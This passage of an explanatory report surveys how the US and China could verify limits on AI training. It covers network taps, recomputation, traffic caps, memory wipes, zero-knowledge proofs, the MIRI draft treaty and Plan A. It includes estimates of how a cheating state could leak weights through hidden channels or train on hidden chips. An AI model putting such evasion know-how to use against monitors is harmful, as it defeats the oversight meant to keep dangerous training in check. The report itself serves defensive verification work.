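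Both sides would also have to check that the finished chips match the published design. They could inspect the factory together, then pick finished processors at random, cut them open and compare them with the design. By the same sampling formula that Shavit used, examining 299 would give a 95 percent chance of finding an alteration present in 1 percent of them. Even if each examination destroyed an AI chip worth $30,000, the hardware would cost only about $9 million. The 95 percent figure assumes that inspectors will recognize the alteration when they see it. That is more plausible for a small, simple processor than for an AI chip with 80 billion transistors, whose design Nvidia would also want to keep secret.

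The question of who controls the device remains even if it is open. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues themselves concede that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as violating their sovereignty. A would give up less by accepting a chip that only signs statements for B to read than by accepting one that obeys B's licenses. Any first agreement would probably have to rely on the signed statements.

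### American legislation on chip location

Congress is close to requiring the simplest of these mechanisms, for a different purpose. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on March 26 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*).

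Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do what it required. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account. Nvidia's later conduct makes his account easier to believe. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for American government audits.

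On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal lists three bills, including the Chip Security Act, and says Scott's approval was the last they needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. As of December 4, it had not become law, and the final text was still to come.

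The version Huizenga offered in June (2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for AI data center chips sold abroad. The department could choose periodic audits, statements from a trusted company, location checks based on signal delay, or another effective method. It would not have to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the chips. If the act passes in this form in December 2026, the first requirements will be due by December 2027.

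Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the act's "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so a site's owners could move incriminating items before inspectors arrive. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. The act would let the department keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, but would not require it to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. It would in effect be the early register that Koopmanschap and Barten hoped for, but only for American exports. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip.

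The package is one-sided as preparation for a treaty with China. One of its other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would give China more reason to rely on its own chips, which the Chip Security Act does not cover. Huizenga's text also exempts every chip inside the United States, so it would give China no information about American data centers. Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains when Congress moved to put them into the defense bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

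## Can data centers be checked without trusting either side's chips?

Engineers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both parties to a nuclear treaty could trust. Naci Cankaya, who also wrote the Berkeley workshop account, writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that they failed with all but extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can also sabotage a chip by changing only how it treats the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya concludes that researchers should mostly stop trying to make AI chips that two rivals both trust. Cankaya's draft design, which MIRI published in June 2026, leaves A's chips as they are and puts devices on the cables around them. Each state relies on its own electronics, and both have to trust only optical components that are simple enough to inspect.

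*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the outline that the participants in Berkeley had mostly agreed on. In it, the prover declares its work, devices added to the data center gather evidence, and a separate cluster that can send out very little data does the checking.

Suppose states A and B have agreed to stop large training runs, and A declares that a data center with 100,000 chips does only inference. B wants to check this but doesn't need to rule out every stray calculation. Plan A (unrelated to state A), a 2026 proposal for an international agreement, assumes that even at best, about 0.1 percent of the world's compute would escape monitoring. If A could train freely on those unmonitored chips, B would gain little by slowing training on the monitored ones more than a thousandfold.

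### From cable to verdict

The data center's chips sit in pods, groups of up to a few hundred connected to the outside only through monitored links. A customer's question enters a pod and the answer leaves it over these links. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, sends a copy of the signal to a network tap. The tap computes a hash for each small group of data and sends only the hashes to B. Another splitter gives A a copy of everything the tap sends, so A can compute the same hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. A keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which job.

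B can later challenge a random selection of hashes at any time. A must then load the matching data, with the details needed to repeat the computation, into an isolated cluster in its own building. The cluster contains at least three sets of computers from different supply chains. A trusts one set, B trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. Each set checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation, and checks whether the agreement allows it. If the sets' outputs match, both states receive a short result, which only needs to list the hashes checked when nothing is wrong.

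B's trusted computer can be small and simple because it can send the heavy computation to untrusted commercial AI chips. It gives those chips the inputs but not the answer A claimed, so they cannot copy it.

If A cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge. When recomputation gives a different answer, the result is harder to interpret, because A's account may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned. Cankaya warns that cheating becomes less risky if A can always blame a technical fault, but that the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every fault as cheating. The draft leaves open how the two states would investigate.

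### What B learns and what A could lose

The tap gives B only hashes, but B could try to guess the text that produced them. If each hash covered a single token, B could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up each hash to read A's answers. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing more text at a time solves this problem.

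The team estimates that storage would account for less than 1 percent of the data center's cost, even under assumptions that deliberately overstate how much data must be kept. It assumed that 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second and wrap every token in 200 bytes of formatting. A would then have to keep about 1.26 × 10^18 bytes for each year of operation, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Taps at the edge of the site would add less than 0.01 percent to the data center's cost, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Tapping the much faster links inside the building would be harder.

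Recomputation puts far more at risk, because computers that B supplied handle A's weights, code and customers' questions in readable form. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), by Rinberg and colleagues, describes a similar checking server for detecting the theft of a company's weights. The server is secure only if it runs its code correctly, so they suggest keeping the code simple and perhaps having separate teams run several independent servers.

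Cankaya thinks engineers could limit hidden transmissions from a monitored building to less than kilobits per second, but that eliminating them would be much harder. At one kilobit per second, sending out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But a 1,000-word description of a training method is only about 50,000 bits and could be sent in under a minute. Cankaya therefore wants the checking cluster to be isolated much more strictly than the rest of the data center, which is practical because the cluster might fill only three racks. The verdicts could also leak information, since B's computer could signal one bit each time it deliberately caused a fault, so the states would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

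The draft requires the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The guards, enclosures and inspections could make this target hard to meet.

### Reproducing an answer exactly

The rounding differences that complicate proof-of-learning also affect inference, where they depend on details such as how many requests a chip processed at once. If B accepts small differences between A's answer and the recomputed one, A can hide some information in a model's ordinary output. *Fingerprinting* estimates that A could hide about 0.1 bits per token under the checks that Rinberg and colleagues devised. In the worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

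This matters for A's claim to do only inference. A tap at the edge of a pod does not record what the chips inside are computing, so A could still start a secret training run. The tap is meant to stop A from getting the results out without leaving a hash it cannot explain, but a large hidden channel would let A get them out without leaving such a hash.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, offers a remedy. A records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how it divided the model among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so A has to record just one whole number for each pass through the model. Software on other hardware can then imitate A's rounding step by step. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, using a program not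 yet optimized for speed.

Developers could also make their chips give the same answer every time. *Fingerprinting* points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that does this for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. This is encouraging because the model serves real customers. The DeepSeek example does not settle what to do about the other data that leave a pod, such as file transfers and maintenance traffic. Cankaya lists as an open question how much of this data A could realistically make reproducible.

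### How much to recheck

B again relies on sampling. Suppose the checking cluster has 1 percent of the data center's compute, and repeating a computation takes ten times as much compute as A originally used. The cluster can then recheck 0.1 percent of A's computations. If 1,000 of A's computations are false, B has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) of catching at least one. With 3,000 false computations, the chance is 95 percent.

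Whether A could accomplish anything with 3,000 false computations depends on how big each one is. If a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, a very long job of a million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Three thousand such jobs add up to 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of A and B's limit of 10^26. This holds only if something prevents A from presenting an enormous computation as a single job.

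### Telling inference from training

A successful recomputation shows that A ran the program it declared. B still has to check that the program was not training a model. B's computers could examine the code inside the checking cluster, but A might make the code hard to understand, and no general procedure can classify every program correctly. Plan A avoids much of this difficulty by permitting only approved models and approved inference code. The cluster then has to confirm that each sampled job used them.

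*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper by Daniel Reuter and colleagues, proposes a test based mainly on size. They call a workload compartmentalized if it divides into separate jobs that all start from the same frozen model, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation. Answering questions fits this description, and even a million-token prompt takes up only about 2 megabytes.

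Training does not fit, because each step starts from the model state that the previous step produced. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, that state would take up 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times as much as the long prompt. A could try to declare an entire training run as one job, but a run on a trillion tokens would need a million times as much input as the prompt and far more computation than the limit allows.

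B can check these limits without reading A's code or data, so the recomputation could take place on A's own machines. B would confirm only that the hashes match and that each job stayed within the limits. This would remove the greatest danger to A's secrets. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center could not pass the test while running frontier training, even with a training algorithm designed to defeat it. Before relying on that argument, the two governments would want experts to try to defeat the test.

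Rollouts for reinforcement learning remain a problem because they are genuine inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judges that current prototypes for verifying inference are probably ineffective, largely because of rollouts. If A updates the weights on hidden chips, B has to control both which weights enter the monitored pods and what comes out.

### Limits on the connections between racks

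Plan A also includes the kind of communication limit that Scher and Thiergart favored. Racks in a large data center usually have two networks, a fast one for training updates and another for questions and answers. Plan A would remove the fast network between racks and cap the speed of the other. A cap of 10 megabytes a second per rack should be enough for text, but sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take more than a day.

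Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes such a scheme in detail. Lucid, a startup that develops verification technology, would make each rack of 72 chips a pod with enough memory to run the largest permitted model, assumed to have 6 trillion weights. It would cap traffic at 125 megabytes a second in each direction. A router would also assign requests to pods at random, making it hard for a pod to send data to a specific other pod.

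Lucid then considered an operator trying to train a model ten times larger. The data needed during training would fill the fast memory of at least 36 racks, which would have to communicate constantly over slow links. Lucid estimates that this would take at least 350 times as much chip time as usual, and more probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. Near the 350-fold minimum, a run of 10^27 FLOP that normally takes 32,000 chips three months would take 720,000 chips about four years.

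Lucid used an AI research tool to calculate these figures for a design that nobody had yet built or attacked. The figures apply only to models larger than the permitted size. A could train a smaller model within one rack and never use the slow links. Under Lucid's assumptions about speed, one rack could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, or 9 percent of A and B's limit. Traffic limits would therefore support a ban on larger models much better than they would support A's claim to do no training at all. Lucid accepts that recomputation, if it works, can give stronger guarantees.

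The scheme protects secrets well because B measures only the volume of traffic. Developers would bear most of the inconvenience. A model inside the pod could no longer search the web or run code while answering a question. Instead, it would have to send out a request, and an outside system would return the result as a new question.

### Proving that memory is empty

Limits on traffic work better if A cannot accumulate the results of hidden work inside a rack. B could require A to erase the rack's memory at intervals and reload only approved models. B would then need proof of the erasure, which it would usually get by having A fill the memory with other data.

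B sends a short random number. The machine uses it to compute a long series of labels, each depending on earlier ones, and writes them into every part of its memory. B then asks for the labels at randomly chosen locations and sets a very short deadline. The machine can return them at once if it stored them, but if it kept other data in those locations, it has to recompute the missing labels, which takes too long. B learns nothing about what the memory held before.

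Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes early experiments with this method. Amodo first tried it on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The server's main processor could compute about 41,000 hashes within a one-millisecond deadline, so Amodo used labels that take at least 65,536 hashes to recompute.

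The process is slow because the labels that B can safely ask for depend on many temporary ones. Filling 130 gigabytes as one large calculation would have taken 61 hours. Amodo made this much faster by dividing the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel. It estimates that filling a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, one of the units that make up a rack, would take 43 minutes, excluding the tray's disks.

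Including the disks raises the estimate to about 24 hours. Amodo got this figure by filling a one-terabyte drive, which took about an hour and 35 minutes, and scaling the time up to 15 terabytes. The drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. The estimate is based on a single drive, and writing to several at once could be much faster.

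It is also unclear how much data would survive erasure. By one outside reading of Amodo's figures, more than 100 terabytes would remain in a full rack, mostly in spare disk capacity that a computer cannot normally reach. That could hold a hundred copies of a model with a trillion weights. Amodo expects less than one gigabyte to remain once it has built a minimal operating system, though this figure may not include the spare capacity. Keeping disks out of the racks would avoid most of the delay and most of the leftover space. Erasing a tray once a day would then take about 3 percent of its time.

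### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could give B the benefit of recomputation without placing a computer near A's secrets. A commits to a model in advance, and B picks some of the model's recorded answers. A then proves that the model produced each answer from the recorded question, without revealing the weights. Most existing systems do reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers. Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they mature.

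The usual objection is that proofs take too much computation. In August 2026 one commentator on Plan A experimented with very small models and found that proving a token took over a million times as long as producing it. But A has to prove only the tokens that B selects. If A set aside 0.1 percent of its compute for proofs, it could prove one token in a billion. The data center in the storage estimate produces 2 × 10^8 tokens a second, so B could check about 17,000 a day. A could expect to falsify roughly a billion tokens before being caught, and these could hide at most a few gigabytes of data.

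A reader who had consulted specialists then corrected the calculation. Each token depends on all the text before it, so the proof has to cover that text as well. If the average context is 10,000 tokens long, a proof takes about 10,000 times more computation than the commentator had assumed. A could prove only one token in 10 trillion, or fewer than two a day, and tens of terabytes could get out before B had a good chance of noticing. The specialists said solutions were on the way.

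Cankaya estimates that proofs would take much less computation, based on results from zkLLM, an existing proof system. zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a model's entire pass over 2,048 tokens, which spreads the computation for the context over all of them. Cankaya applied this speed to a data center with 200,000 chips.

| Proofs a day | Chips needed for a model with 13 billion weights | Chips needed for a model 100 times larger | Share of false answers B could rule out with 95% confidence |
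|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10 | 100 | Above 0.28% |
| 11,000 | 100 | 1,000 | Above 0.028% |
| 108,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Above 0.0028% |

Half a percent of the chips would be enough to run the strictest of these checks on the smaller model. The column for the larger model is based on the assumption that the computing power needed for the checks will keep growing as slowly as it did in tests on models of up to 13 billion weights.

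But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which does not exactly reproduce the rounding on A's chips. In the August experiments, whole-number proofs took about a tenth as much computation as exact ones but typically left A about 0.3 bits of freedom per token. At 2 × 10^8 tokens a second, that is 60 million bits a second, a larger leak than the one exact recomputation is meant to close. Cankaya describes proving the exact arithmetic as an open and intricate problem.

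Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic, even about training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, they dispute the common judgment that zero-knowledge proofs of training are impractical at the largest scale. Liang and colleagues had judged that proving the full training process would take too much computation even for much smaller models.

### Pilots and hostile testing

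Cankaya wrote or co-wrote the reference design, the *Fingerprinting* paper, the work on exact recomputation and the workshop account, so the agreement among them is weak evidence that the approach will work, and tests by other people matter more.

When *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* appeared, the device it proposed existed only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. The separate parts are better proven. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from the headers of data packets at full speed. The team thinks a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, with one server standing in for the data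 center.

Amodo Design is attempting something close to this. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after AI developers called for verification tools in July 2026, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The recomputation is checked with DiFR, a statistical method that tolerates small differences between the original answer and the recomputed one. The pilot should show whether the equipment works together under normal conditions, but it will not by itself show that exact recomputation is practical.

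Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a harsher test that the company is preparing at a government-funded research institute, on a cluster that runs real work. The institute's own specialists will decide how to attack the equipment and try to defeat it, without Lucid reviewing their plan beforehand. Lucid and the institute agree before testing begins on how to publish the results, including failures.

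This arrangement gives Lucid little opportunity to hide a weakness, so the findings should be more credible than any developer's assessment of its own design. A state would still be a more dangerous opponent than the institute because, as Cankaya notes, it could build a copy of the whole system and practice in secret until an attack worked reliably.

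## How far does present capacity fall short of what draft treaties require?

The size of the shortfall depends on the treaty, as two detailed plans show. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement that would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published AI 2040: Plan A, in which the United States and China slow progress so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both plans start with a deal between Washington and Beijing and assume that each government expects the other to cheat. But the MIRI draft could start with little new technology if it had enough inspectors, while Plan A relies on equipment that engineers have not finished.

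### What the MIRI draft would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement. The weights of many such models are already public, so nobody can recall them, but a state can still try to limit how much people change them.

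These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues chose a lower figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they expected better algorithms to produce more capable models with the same compute.

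The draft covers every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Once the agreement entered into force, each party would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, gather them into declared facilities and hand over a register. The register would give the location of each cluster and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. The party would then have to update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and treat broken chips as working ones until officials had certified their destruction. Owners of large data centers could keep their chips where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into a bigger building and use them remotely. Of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one would consolidate chips in monitored facilities.

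The 16-chip limit should make an illegal run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be worthwhile. At the speed assumed in the first section, 16 chips would need almost five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only about six months to exceed the limit on further training of older models. Inspectors would have no routine way to detect that further training, so the parties would have to rely on sales records, informants and the law.

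A developer seeking permission for a medium-sized training run would have to submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be on site. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. Much of the technical work on verification aims to spare developers this kind of exposure. The draft allows this exposure, with safeguards meant to limit it. Inspectors would be supervised, what they looked at would be logged, and they would be forbidden to take data away.

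The draft could start before most of the devices exist because inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of the draft's rules, if inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Without the missing technology, the parties would therefore lose computing power, but they would not necessarily be able to cheat.

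Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state, provided the state feared the consequences of being caught. They are optimistic that engineers could then retrofit existing chips in one to two years, if the parties had already located the chips. Inspectors could then visit less often, and more chips could go back to useful work.

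The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms, because a limit on compute alone would let developers keep improving their models in other ways. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Each government would watch for forbidden work through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering, so this part of the draft will never depend much on equipment.

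### What Plan A would require

Plan A lets AI development continue in monitored data centers, under a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. Its main prohibition is on rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can follow. An inspector therefore has to find out both how large a training run is and how much research AI systems are doing.

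In *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to licensed data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. He estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Alexander is well informed but not neutral, since he wrote a small part of Plan A and has recommended grants to organizations developing the technology.

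*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a similar share, with about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI in large data centers that governments could declare. It puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and estimates that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

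These two cost figures are roughly consistent. Spread over the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, $1 billion to $9 billion is $50 to $450 a chip, or 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the price of a $30,000 H100. But both figures are optimistic by the field's standards, since even 1 percent of the hardware's cost is described as an ideal in Cankaya's reference design.

The schedule is also tight. In the interview's scenario, a president decides on such a deal in 2028 or 2029. If the equipment takes two years to prepare, serious work on it has to start by the end of 2026 to meet the earlier date. Technicians would then have to install it. If every rack of 72 chips needed one kit, the world would need about 280,000 kits, and technicians would have to install about 770 a day to finish within a year.

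Some requirements can wait. Other countries could join later, although those that host parts of the chip supply chain would have to cooperate early. Plan A also calls for new data centers to be easy to destroy if the deal collapses, so that nobody resumes the race with far more compute than before. One way is to build American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a war. This applies only to data centers built after the deal, so nobody has to arrange it in advance. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. American officials could then practice verification at home before doing it in China.

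Plan A would also reduce the need for secrecy. Developers would have to publish their training methods and what goes on in their research data centers, so an inspector who saw training code would learn little that wasn't already public. Customers' conversations would stay private, and the hardest confidentiality problems would remain in the data centers that serve customers.

### How much hidden compute is too much?

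Plan A allows for about 1.5 percent of chips escaping detection, or about 300,000 of the 20.2 million. At the speed assumed in the first section, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows, in less than two and a half hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten days. Even in Plan A's best case, in which only 0.1 percent escape, the 20,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half.

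The AI Futures Project can accept this because it considers how a hidden project would fare against everyone else. Kokotajlo argues that a state training in secret on 1.5 percent of the chips could not keep up with open projects using the other 98.5 percent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that such a secret project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This is one reason the group wants to finish the whole program within that time.

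Scher and colleagues reject measuring unmonitored chips as a share of the total. They think the absolute number matters, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would be just as deadly if it came from a small project. A verifier can tolerate a few hidden data centers if the main fear is that a rival will pull ahead, but 300,000 missing chips mean that verification has failed if the main fear is that anyone at all will build superintelligence. The two plans therefore need quite different search capabilities, even though both describe the task as locating the world's chips.

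Public knowledge falls well short of either standard. Epoch AI has traced most frontier chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that its survey of data centers accounts for the location of only 15 percent of those chips. The survey covered only large facilities that researchers could confirm from public sources. A government could order companies to declare the rest, which would close most of the gap but would not reveal chips that a cheating government wanted to hide.

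### People and money

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on AI verification. The Berkeley workshop drew about 40 people, which is consistent with that estimate. The AViD workshop in May drew more than twice as many, but it also covered other uses of the same tools. The count would be much higher if it included every specialist in chip security, and might be lower if it included only people with a full-time job in treaty verification.

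Those 50 people are mostly designers, and a treaty also needs people to carry out the checks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts. Not all of them do AI work, but suppose 500 do, and the United States and China each want one inspector at every site around the clock. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, so the two countries would need about 5,000 inspectors in total. If the inspectors came only during office hours, the countries would need 1,000. These staffing assumptions are invented, since the MIRI draft doesn't specify a number of inspectors and leaves the budget to its governing council.

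Some inspectors would be hard to recruit. An inspector who checks training code for forbidden techniques has to be able to recognize new ones, and the people best able to do that are the researchers whose work the draft would restrict. Some of them might be available to recruit if the restrictions put them out of work.

The most specific American funding figure is IFP's request that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. Verification would be only one of CAISI's tasks. IFP also recommends that two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, set up verification programs, which suggests that neither had an adequate one in August. IFP would leave prizes for verification technology to philanthropists. Alexander does not say how large the grants he recommended were.

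Based on the headcount, a rough guess is that the field spends $15 million a year, or $300,000 for each of 50 people, including equipment and overhead. Even if the true figure is several times higher, it is tiny compared with the billions budgeted in Plan A for its first hardware. But most of those billions would pay for manufacturing and installation, which come after the design work. Some experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought tens of millions could bring verification hardware to production. By that estimate, the next stage would cost perhaps two to six times what the field spends now, and a single large donor or a modest government program could make up the difference.

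Deployment would be expensive, but the chips cost far more. Even if the monitoring equipment cost $9 billion, that would be 1.5 percent of the roughly $600 billion needed to buy 20.2 million chips at $30,000 each. Two governments that really wanted the agreement could afford it. Engineers would also need time to test the equipment, and extra money could speed up testing only to a limited extent.

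### Prototypes and institutions

The equipment is still being piloted on a rack or a few servers at a time. Amodo reports that one adversarial testbed is in operation. IFP recommends building more testbeds and, eventually, a data center that is verifiable throughout. Until somebody builds one, Alexander's estimate of one to two years rests on tests at a small fraction of the scale that Plan A needs.

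Plan A also depends on kits that would restrict existing chips to inference. A follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says parts of this are in progress but need more work. The kits are needed because replacing existing chips with new ones that have built-in safeguards would take years, longer than the plan allows.

Institutions are further behind than equipment. The MIRI draft would set up a Coalition Technical Body with divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use, controlling research, pooling information and reviewing technical rules, as well as administrative and legal staff. The body would sit under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, either of which could veto the body's decisions. Both countries would also continue their own intelligence work and share responsibility for inspections, so the draft combines a standing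 agency like the IAEA with the kind of mutual checking used in arms control treaties.

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and let the other side see what they were doing, with no single global regulator. This would avoid a long negotiation over a new international agency, but each government would need a force of auditors to send abroad and a national regulator that understood AI.

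Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a domestic arrangement that combines the ability to test models, authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy, diplomacy and access to top leaders. An American delegation's experts on network taps might therefore lack the authority to promise access to a military data center, and the officials with that authority might not know what to ask for in return. The paper is about a dialogue on AI safety, which requires far less of the two governments than a treaty would.

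Taiwan is a further difficulty, because TSMC is based there and Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. An AI treaty could use a similar arrangement, but it would have to be negotiated before inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

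The 120-day deadline also leaves little time for domestic law. In the United States, moving privately owned chips might require the government to use eminent domain and compensate the owners. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate the large data centers within days or weeks. They concede that gathering the smaller clusters could take longer, because existing facilities might not have enough room for them.

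The table compares these needs with what exists in late 2026.

| Need | Plan and timing | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites | Both plans, at the start | Available |
| Inspectors from both countries | Both plans, at the start | Missing |
| Complete register of large clusters | Both plans, at the start (within 120 days in the MIRI draft) | Missing |
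| Means of finding hidden sites of 10,000 chips or more | Both plans, at the start | Available, but unreliable if the owner conceals the site |
| Means of finding hidden clusters of 17 to 1,000 chips | MIRI draft, within 120 days | Missing, apart from informants and sales records |
| Joint tracking of new chips from the factory | Both plans, at the start | Missing, though American export controls offer a model |
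| Devices that show what a data center is computing | Plan A, after one to two years of development; useful but not essential at first in the MIRI draft | In prototype |
| Kits that restrict existing chips to inference | Plan A, on the same schedule | Missing as a finished kit, with some parts in development |
| On-chip monitoring that can withstand a state | MIRI draft, after two to five years | Missing |
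| Joint technical body | MIRI draft, at the start | Missing |
| National regulators able to work with each other | Plan A, at the start | Missing |

As the first row shows, the methods for physical inspections already exist, which is why Scher and Thiergart could say that inspections might start immediately. But the two countries have no inspectors to send. Governments could hire and train inspectors faster than engineers can redesign a chip, so a count of missing items overstates how far the MIRI draft would be from ready if both governments were determined to have it. Determination would help Plan A less, because its equipment also has to pass testing.

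### Existing inspectorates for scale

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and had about $150 million for verification in 2022, according to Baker. That is roughly $210,000 per facility. At that rate, inspecting the 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts would cost between $70 million and $280 million a year. The IAEA's verification budget is thus about the right size for an agreement covering only large sites.

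The MIRI draft concerns much smaller data centers. The source that counted the large ones estimates that there are 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. Inspecting all of them at the IAEA's average cost would take $2 billion to $6 billion a year, and the draft's limit is lower still, at 16 H100s. This is a good argument for the draft's rule that owners must consolidate their chips, which would leave inspectors fewer buildings to visit. If there were still too many, the technical body could order further consolidation.

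Chemical weapons inspectors have had fewer production sites to deal with. States have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and most have verifiably destroyed them. Once inspectors have confirmed that a factory is gone, they have little more to do there. A data center keeps operating, and its owner can switch its chips to a different task in seconds. The sensor network that monitors the nuclear test ban isn't a closer model, because no such network could detect a training run from another continent.

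The IAEA is an imperfect guide to what an AI agency would cost. Its average cost covers both small research reactors and huge fuel plants, and its inspectors visit many sites only occasionally. The MIRI draft calls for ongoing access and, for medium-sized training runs, on-site approval. But data centers contain no radioactive material, and cameras and network devices could handle much of the monitoring. The IAEA also had decades to grow, while an AI agency would have to monitor millions of chips from its first day.

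### A threshold that buys less each year

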